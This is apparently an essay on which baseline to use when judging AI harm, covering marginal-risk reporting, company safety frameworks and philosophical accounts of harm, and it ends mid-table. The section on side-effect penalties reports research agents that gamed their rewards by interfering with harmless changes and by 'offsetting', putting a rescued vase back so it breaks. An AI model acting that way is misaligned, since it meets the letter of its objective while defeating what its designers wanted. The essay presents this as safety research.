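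In the newspaper case, Petersson's argument is that if the town had not had both chatbots, it would still have had one. That is true of what would most likely have happened. But someone who asks whether the two chatbots together left the town worse off is usually comparing it with a town that has neither. An evaluator can state that baseline and report a loss of 10 points without claiming that the town was ever likely to have neither chatbot. Petersson's objection seems right about the meaning of "harm" if harm has to make a difference, but the comparison with neither chatbot is still just as informative.

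*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) raises other problems for the group account, some of which apply to the pairs in the table. In one case, two people inject a man with substances that are harmless separately but deadly when mixed. Each injection does harm by the individual test, as each fraud tool does. But because each injection alone counts as a smaller group that passes, the basic account implies that the two injections do not harm the man *together*, which is very hard to believe.

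Feit's fuller account avoids this by also counting any group made up of harmful groups as harmful. In the hospital case, each alarm is harmful given the other, so the pair counts as harmful. But patients would be worse off with neither alarm, so the pair also counts as beneficial if the account treats benefits the same way as harms. Carlson and colleagues illustrate this objection with a man who takes two painkillers when one would have cured his headache without giving him heartburn. They argue that nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall to the same person.

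In their last case, one man shoots and kills another, and a second gunman then fires at the body. The second gunman would have killed the victim if the first had not. The group account places both shots in the harmful group, although the second did not harm the victim. Likewise, suppose that A alone had closed the newspaper, and that B came out a year later and would have closed it if A had not. The account would include B's release in the group that harmed the town, even though the newspaper had already closed.

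Belonging to a harmful group is therefore weak evidence against any particular company. But these problems don't affect the welfare figures, because those depend only on which systems the baseline leaves out.

### "Someone else would build it"

A company can use the individual test as a defence by arguing that someone else would have released a product just like its own, so its release left nobody worse off. In the newspaper example, this defence is true of both companies, and if both use it, nobody has to answer for the town's loss. Developers make a related comparison when they judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a stated baseline.

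The defence depends first on a prediction about what a rival would have done, which may be wrong or only partly right. The rival might have taken longer or built something less harmful. Suppose a product costs people $1 million a year and a rival would have released an identical one two years later. The company that released it first did $2 million of harm, and the defence covers only the harm after those two years.

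The prediction that someone else would build the product may also depend on the company making the prediction. Parfit considers two gunmen who each agree to shoot only because the other will. By the time they fire, neither shot makes a difference. But by agreeing, each gunman made the other's shot more likely, and Parfit thinks this is what each did wrong. If AI companies build a product because each expects the others to, then each company's announcement is part of why someone else would build it.

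Even a company that had no influence on its rivals' plans may have some chance of changing their minds by holding back. Parfit argues that if holding back can't make things worse, then any chance that enough others will do the same is a reason to do it. If holding back alone has a cost, the chance has to be large enough to justify it. In the example of the three companies with financial agents, welfare was 110 if all released now, 108 if one waited alone and 125 if all waited. If one company's decision to wait would lead the other two to follow with probability *q*, waiting is better for people when

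125*q* + 108(1 − *q*) > 110,

that is, when *q* is above about 12%. A company that uses the defence should therefore be fairly sure that its rivals would not follow.

By 1988 Parfit had withdrawn his earlier claim that we need to appeal to what people do together. He now held that if two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, then judging only by what actually happened, they act wrongly together but neither acts wrongly individually. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question, which for Parfit depends on what each intended and had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other is as guilty as any murderer. Similarly, a company that expected its product to do harm, and only later learned that a rival had been about to release the same thing, can't use the rival as an excuse.

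A company that knew about the rival all along has a better case. Parfit accepts that if each gunman is certain the other will shoot, and they have not agreed to do so, the effects of a single shot may not make it wrong. He would then ask why each of them fired. *Overdetermination and Obligation* goes further and argues that in such cases the intentions of those who act determine what is permissible and affect who is liable to pay compensation. Petersson adds that people can share responsibility for an outcome none of them could have prevented, because they still helped cause it.

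In a stronger version of the defence, the company says that a less careful rival would have built something worse. Its product then counts as a benefit by the individual test. Carlson and colleagues illustrate what is odd about this with a man who flies into a rage and chokes someone. If he hadn't learned anger management techniques, he would have dismembered his victim instead. The victim is better off than if the man had not choked him, yet the choking clearly harms him. Carlson and colleagues conclude that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened can't fully capture this.

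That may well be right about harm, but it doesn't give an evaluator a baseline to subtract from the actual outcome. It also doesn't settle what the careful company should do. If the worse product would replace the careful company's, people are better off if the company stays in the market, even though its product harms some of them.

Even if the defence works for one company, it can't show that the companies together have done no damage, because if all of them were removed, nobody would be left to build a replacement. A government that could stop both news chatbots would have to compare the town as it is with the town as it would be if it still had its newspaper, unless a company the government couldn't stop would supply a third chatbot.

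## How do developers and AI systems respond to the baseline they are judged by?

AI companies know how others will judge their products, and they often choose the standard themselves. Developers can also train an AI agent to keep the world close to some baseline. In both cases the choice of baseline changes behaviour, so a bad baseline can cause harm as well as lead people to misjudge it.

### Marginal risk and its two baselines

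A developer assessing a new model can estimate its *absolute risk*, the total chance of serious harm, or its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure and usually sensible. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but testers can give people the same task with and without a model and compare the results.

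*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the subtraction in two steps. For a type of cyberattack, for example, analysts first use historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models. They then estimate the risk with language models in use. This works less well for the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because that risk has no history without AI.

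Even where there is a history, analysts have to decide what it includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the baseline could exclude current AI systems or include them, and that including them could mean counting the company's own systems or only its competitors'. In 2025, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* named the two main choices. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

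The two baselines move further apart with every release. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a company's rule forbids any model that adds more than 1 point to the baseline.

| Model | Total added risk | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 points | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes |
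| Second | 1.0 | 0.5, passes | 1.0, just passes |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.5, passes | 1.5, fails |
| Tenth | 5.0 | 0.5, passes | 5.0, fails |

By the tenth model, the added risk is five times the limit, even though every model passed the comparison with its predecessor. A developer could also exploit the rule by releasing four models that each add half a point, all of which would pass, instead of one model that adds 2 points and would fail.

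Risk grows even faster if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. If each model may raise the risk by a fifth, ten models can multiply it by about six. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when existing models are the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

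Other industries rarely allow this kind of drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but it allows no increase in risk, so even the first of the ten models would fail. American aviation has a fixed limit that stays the same even after another airline has a crash. Under that limit, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

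Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could let the total risk from AI rise undetected, especially when companies use different baselines or compare themselves with each other. They present this as an unsolved problem and don't estimate how much this has already happened. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers declare their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

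### What company frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they will handle the most serious risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

| Company and version reviewed | How other companies' models affect the standard |
|---|---|
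| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It may lower safeguards if a competitor reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a competitor's high-risk model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
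| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which might include other models |

Read literally, Meta's test has the same flaw as judging the two news chatbots one at a time. If either of two models could enable the same attack, neither counts as critical under the test. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

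OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework, the document in the table, remains the foundation of its approach. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for adjusting the company's requirements. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

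The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. If a competitor's safeguards blocked 60% of dangerous requests, a company that had blocked 95% could drop to 65% and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but the company itself judges whether it does.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. The May 2025 version no longer required an emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February and last updated in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit Anthropic to acting alone on the industry-wide recommendations.

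If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain in a public report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August 2026 report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk.

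Two of the policy's danger thresholds use other baselines. One covers help with new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic compares that help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can't pass merely because last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

The other threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as its earlier trend and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that pace would mean two years' worth of that progress in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

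Suppose that other obstacles would have slowed the yearly gain to threefold without AI tools, and that AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace relative to a no-AI world, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But progress is still on its old trend, so the second test isn't met. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026, explaining that the test is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady overall pace gives reason to expect the trend to continue. That purpose is reasonable, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the test. If the other obstacles then disappeared, progress could suddenly accelerate.

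### The case for matching competitors

Anthropic defends its new approach by arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the example of the ten models, a developer that stopped before the third would achieve little if competitors released the remaining eight anyway. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

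*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI agrees in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting constraints is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't fulfil, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

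A more basic objection is that a company may be wrong about how little its own safeguards matter. Williams and colleagues note that to judge this, a company would have to know that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and companies keep many of their safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also gives a company a motive to conclude that its rival has weaker safeguards.

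Even a correct assessment doesn't guarantee that total risk stays the same. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Accidents generally increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. Dangerous health advice seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users of the careless company's chatbot each year and 1 in a million users of the careful company's, for a total of 1,100 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 2,000, and the additional 900 are people the careless company was not already harming.

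Marginal risk is most misleading when several companies could each cause the same catastrophe. Suppose three companies each have an independent chance of causing it, and we compare the risk from all three with the risk from two.

| Chance for each company | Total risk from three | Risk added by the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

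When the risks are small, the third company adds nearly its full share. But as the companies go from dangerous to extremely dangerous, the third company's marginal risk falls, because the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk would think the third company had become safer.

The comparison also affects what competitors do next. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies each add 0.2 points of risk with good safeguards and 1 point without them. If one company drops its safeguards, the total rises from 1 point to 1.8. Each of the others can then say that dropping its own would add only 0.8 points, but if they all do so, the total reaches 5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also count the systems they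 expect competitors to build, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The defence might not work in court either. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies with asbestos mines, using the example of a worker who develops a fatal illness after working at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, but courts in some places would hold every mine liable. A company that installed safeguards and later weakened them would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

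Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has a clear lead in developing such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case for safety. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may not have.

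In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. He says Anthropic's founders believed the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist, though nobody can observe that world. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so the company's net effect depends on which influence is larger.

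At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company evidently thinks it can accept some delay without a binding agreement. But pausing releases harms its research much less than pausing development would, and Amodei still considers a development pause infeasible and undesirable. It is too early to tell whether competitors will also pause or take Anthropic's customers instead.

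### Agents that avoid side effects

A company can decide how to respond to a baseline, whereas an AI agent can learn a response that nobody intended. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase that stands in the way. To discourage this without listing every possible accident, a developer can subtract a penalty:

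total reward = task reward − β · *d*(current state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how much that matters. Krakovna and colleagues mainly measured *d* by how many possible states of the world had become harder to reach. Breaking a vase scores badly because the agent can never get back to any state in which the vase is whole.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt in a simulated sushi restaurant carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square, and it could do so just as quickly without touching the food. But it took the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi. It had learned to block a harmless change made by someone else, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

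The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to remove it. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point for each step the vase stays off the belt and 15 steps remain, leaving it safe earns 50 − 15 = 35 points. Putting it back after two steps earns 50 − 2 = 48 points, but the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, because the agent collects its reward and then undoes its own good result.

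The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so it resets at every step. The agent receives one penalty for removing the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back.

This version misses delayed effects unless it is corrected. If an agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase breaks only later, and by then the updated baseline already includes a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the whole future after each action with the future if the agent had done nothing.

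The table gives results for the version of the main measure that also counts states the agent can still reach, but more slowly. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as intended, and 0 means it interfered or offset.

| Baseline in the penalty | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | High |

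The agents with no safety penalty did fairly well in both tests, but adding a penalty with the wrong baseline made them do what the penalty was meant to prevent.

The stepwise baseline can also miss harm that an agent causes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would mean crashing, so the agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A better default would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task, and a world without AI is hard to describe for much the same reason.

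Later work changed both the measure and the role of the baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated goal. Their method avoided many side effects in simulated worlds much larger than those in the early tests. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only if those tasks would also have been achievable under a default course of action. An agent in the sushi restaurant then gains nothing by saving the dish, because the customer would have eaten it by default.

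Offsetting can also be desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock something over. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to do this, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had done nothing. Under the stepwise baseline that reason disappears, since the open door becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent has opened it. No simple rule about when to reset the baseline can make an agent undo its harmful effects but keep its good ones, so someone has to specify which effects people want to keep.

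### When the judged party sets its own baseline

The agents in these experiments could not alter their baselines, because the researchers had fixed them. Companies often have more freedom, and the market for forest-carbon credits shows what can happen when they use it. A project that protects a forest sells credits for the emissions it prevents:

credits = emissions expected without the project − emissions with the project.

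Satellites can measure how much forest is left, but not how much would have been left without the project. For years, the rules generally let project developers estimate this themselves, often from past deforestation in a reference area they had chosen. Developers who predicted more deforestation received more credits, even if their projects protected no more forest.

Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest would be cleared without the project, and 400 are cleared with it. The project earns credits for saving 600 hectares. If similar unprotected forests lost 450 hectares, the project saved only 50, and about 92% of the credits are for forest that would have survived without it.

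In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues reported overstatement on this scale. They compared 26 projects in six countries with combinations of similar unprotected areas and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough public information had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

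Verra, the organisation that certifies most such projects, disputed the methods. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable result. It compared 40 projects with matched areas of forest and found 47% less deforestation in the projects' first five years. A project can protect some forest and still sell far too many credits, and an AI company can likewise reduce risk but exaggerate the reduction.

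Taking the baseline calculation away from developers doesn't solve the problem if they can still choose where to apply it. California set the baseline for its forest credits using the average carbon stored in forests across a region. But as Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, those averages mixed very different kinds of forest, so owners of naturally carbon-rich land could earn credits for trees that were already there, without lying. Badgley and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the credits they analysed were excessive.

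In 2023, Verra introduced a method in which it, rather than each project's developer, supplies the deforestation forecasts. AI has no close equivalent. A company that compares its model with competitors' models can make its own contribution to the danger look smaller by overestimating theirs, much as a forest project gains by predicting heavy logging. Outsiders also cannot turn to a pool of similar companies for comparison, because only a few build the most advanced models.

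Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports when they cover highly capable models and omit important information from the public version. Amodei also wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check a company's claims about its own models, but they would also need access to its competitors to check its claims about them.

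## Which baseline suits which question, and must one be chosen?

Even an evaluator with no stake in the result has to choose a baseline, unless the meaning of "harm" already includes one. Philosophers disagree about whether it does.

*Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) defends the counterfactual comparative account as the one standard comparison. The account leaves open what would have happened had the agent not acted. Eggleston accepts either that the agent does nothing or that the agent isn't there at all. He rejects the assumption that the agent does whatever was next most likely, because a man who choked his victim would then count as a benefactor if anger management techniques had kept him from doing something worse.

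In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) thinks one of his own examples refutes this account. A scientist is about to watch a victim suffer agony, but hands the controls to a visitor. If the visitor presses nothing, the victim suffers in full. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, and each lower number reduces it slightly more, down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. The visitor presses 99. On both of Eggleston's readings this benefits the victim, who would otherwise have suffered a little more. Norcross finds that absurd, since button 0 was just as easy to press.

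Eggleston accepts the result. He says that the visitor deserves severe criticism for doing so little, but that a tiny benefit is still a benefit. He then reverses the case so that someone is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and a visitor presses a button that reduces it slightly. Most people would say this visitor did a little harm, even though other buttons would have taken away far more.

An AI company is in the first visitor's position if its product leaves people slightly better off than no product would, but it could have offered a much better one at no extra cost. On Eggleston's view, the company can truthfully say that it benefits people. Norcross replies that once we know how all the options rank, calling one a benefit adds nothing relevant to the choice. That seems right for judging the company's decision, though Eggleston could still be right about what the word means.

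Norcross also shows that Eggleston's two readings can conflict. Suppose that a bystander would have taken the controls and pressed 0 if the visitor had never come. Pressing 99 is then a benefit compared with the visitor doing nothing, but a harm compared with the visitor being absent. The readings could conflict in an AI market too, because a company that releases nothing may still employ engineers whom a better rival needs and might have hired if the company had never existed. So anyone using even the standard account must still choose between two baselines.

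### Letting the conversation decide, or naming the contrast

On Norcross's own view, *contextualism*, to say that an act harmed someone is to say that it left them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation helps to determine which alternative is appropriate. In an example that Eggleston retells, Norcross's father leaves him half of an estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate may be right that the will harmed him, and people discussing how he treated his father may be right that it benefited him.

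Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act was not harmful." Norcross answers that other words, such as "polite", work this way. People once thought the standards for politeness were the same everywhere, and many now accept that they depend on the setting. He adds that the verdict rarely changes in practice. A poke in the eye with a sharp stick, for example, counts as harm in almost any conversation.

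Arguments about AI are an exception, because the people having them often disagree about the alternative. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that reasonable people can differ over which alternative is appropriate, and that Norcross offers no rule for settling it. Mentioning an alternative can't be enough to make it appropriate, since a defence lawyer doesn't turn three killings into a good deed by pointing out that the client could have killed five.

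Sinnott-Armstrong's own view, *contrastivism*, is that the basic moral facts always include a contrast. In the two-road example, the route assistants are harmful compared with the old trend and beneficial compared with the past. Both statements are true, and nobody has to decide which comparison is relevant. Norcross thinks this is very close to what he already believes.

The drawback is that someone who asks whether the assistants are harmful never gets a yes or no. That hardly matters for a decision, since a city council only needs to compare its options with each other. Courts do need a yes or no because the law penalizes harm as such, so legislators or judges have to choose which alternative to compare against.

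### A minimum level of welfare

Some philosophers try to avoid comparison altogether. Elizabeth Harman holds that to harm people is to cause them "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". A related approach sets a minimum level of welfare and counts causing someone to live below that level as harm. Like Unruh's hybrid account, this approach can count people's poor condition as a harm even if they were badly off before.

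Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, raise two objections. First, a thief who steals half of a lottery jackpot has surely harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Second, using the word "cause" reintroduces the comparison, because the usual way to establish a cause is to ask what would have happened without it.

An invented example shows how much the second objection matters. Suppose that 9 million people in a country would have lived below the minimum without AI, but AI has lifted 3 million of them above it and pushed 2 million others below it, leaving 8 million below. We can count the 8 million without a baseline, but we can't tell how many people AI lifted or pushed down without a description of the country without AI. A minimum is useful for deciding whose losses matter most, but it can't replace the baseline.

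### Harm measured against a default action

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition that an AI system could use in its own decisions. They measure harm against a *default action*, which the person asking the question has to state:

harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)),

benefit = expected value of max(0, *U*(actual) − *U*(default)),

where *U* is how well off a person is. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in average welfare, but reporting the two separately shows something that the average hides.

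Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive, compared with 50 without treatment.

| Per 100 patients | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

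Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Their decision rule chooses the action for which average welfare minus λ times harm is highest, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. If λ is above zero, the rule chooses Treatment 1, as doctors do.

The same split applies to the route assistants. Compared with the past, 90% of drivers save 10 minutes and 10% lose 45. Averaged over all drivers, the benefit is 9 minutes, the harm is 4.5 and the net gain is 4.5. Assistants that saved every driver 4.5 minutes would have the same average effect without harming anyone.

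Richens and colleagues deny that one default suits every case. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has merely failed to benefit him, because she owed him nothing. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Likewise, a doctor who neglects a patient does harm because the default is the standard treatment, while a passing stranger who does nothing causes no harm because doing nothing is the stranger's default.

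They also distinguish total harm from direct harm. Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both. Without Alice's theft, Bob would have nothing, so in total she has left him $1 better off. To find the direct harm, the analyst holds Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have $2, and the direct harm is $1. Similarly, a company can be right that a less careful rival would have built something worse, while a critic is also right that the company's product injured people. The company is describing its total effect, and the critic is describing its direct effect.

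### Harm measured against a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, note that the European Union's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times. They extend the yes-or-no definition that they had given in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and use a *default utility*, a level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. An act does harm only if it causes an outcome below that level when another available act would have led to a better one. The amount is

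harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*),

where *d* is the default level, *u* is how well off the person is, and *u*′ is how well off the person would have been under the alternative that makes this figure largest.

In their example, a restaurant bill comes to $100 and the customary tip is $20, but Alice has only $5 in cash and can't get more. If she leaves $5, she does not harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, she harms him by $4. If she had $30, she would do no harm by leaving $20, even though she could leave more. Under this rule, people do no harm if they do as much as they can or as much as others can expect of them, whichever is less.

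The default can also be a range. A birthday present worth between $15 and $20 might neither harm nor benefit the child who gets it, while a cheaper one would be a harm and a more expensive one a benefit. If a city's default were any average journey between 44 minutes (the best split that drivers would accept) and 54.5 minutes (the past average), the present 50 minutes would be neither harmful nor beneficial. Such a range is hard to justify. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a drug that keeps the illness stable or have surgery that cures it but carries a small risk of death. The drug does more harm if the default is full health, but the surgery does more harm if the default is living with the drug, as the patient has become used to doing.

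The two groups disagree about how many patients are harmed by each treatment for the fatal disease. Richens and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16% and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They get 16% because 20% of patients die under Treatment 1, and they count as harmed the four fifths of those patients whom Treatment 2 would have cured if the treatments work independently.

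They object that on the other definition a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment looks better than Treatment 2. This is true for a doctor who cares only about avoiding harm. But Richens and colleagues' rule also counts average welfare, and it ranks Treatment 2 above no treatment for any λ below 3, since 0.8 − 0.1λ is then more than 0.5.

Richens and colleagues reply that doctors normally describe a drug's harms by comparing it with a placebo, and don't call it harmful because some patients would have done better on another drug. This reply seems stronger for AI products. Almost any chatbot will give some user a worse answer than a rival would have given, so if that counted as harm, almost all chatbots would be harmful, however good they were.

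### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem that arises with more than two options. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

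| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, 1/2 get a cure with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 get a cure without side effects |

We can now compare the treatments in pairs by asking which gives more patients the better outcome. If a patient's results under different treatments are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 7/12 of patients (58%), weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58%, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 25/36 (69%). A hospital that switched whenever most patients would gain could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

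A trial can't show how the same patient would have fared under two treatments, so the true percentages could differ somewhat from these. Sawant and Stensrud calculate that the first two are between 50% and 67% and the last is between 67% and 83%. The circle therefore still holds, except in an extreme case.

The circle arises because the method counts how many patients gain but ignores how much each gains, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a value and ranking treatments by their average. That can't produce a circle, because each treatment gets one number. But the order depends on the values chosen, and two of their scales give different orders.

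| Values, from death to full cure | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Both scales preserve the order of the outcomes, but they rank the treatments in opposite ways. Sawant and Stensrud point out that other scales could produce any ranking of the three treatments.

The circle also depends on a moving baseline, since the hospital compares each new treatment with the previous one. The circle disappears if the baseline stays fixed and the hospital ranks treatments by the share of patients who do better minus the share who do worse.

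| Fixed baseline | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong | None | Weak |
| Strong antibiotics | Weak | Strong | None |
| Weak antibiotics | None | Weak | Strong |

Each row is consistent but differs from every other row. Richens and colleagues' rule also gives each action a single score as long as the default stays the same, so its rankings can't be circular either.

An AI company that tests each update by asking whether most users prefer it to the previous version could have the same problem. Most users might prefer version 2 to version 1, and most might prefer version 3 to version 2, even though most would have been better off staying with version 1. Differences in average welfare don't have this problem because they add up. If version 2 is 3 points better than version 1 and version 3 is 2 points better than version 2, version 3 must be 5 points better than version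 1.

### Which baseline for which decision

A decision-maker should compare the present with what the decision would bring about. In the two-road example, the assistants leave drivers 3.5 minutes worse off than the old trend would have, but banning them wouldn't restore that trend. If drivers have come to depend on the assistants to find the side road, they would all go back to the highway and spend 60 minutes on it, at least until they learned the way again.

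| Decision | Baseline | Result on the two roads (now 50 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
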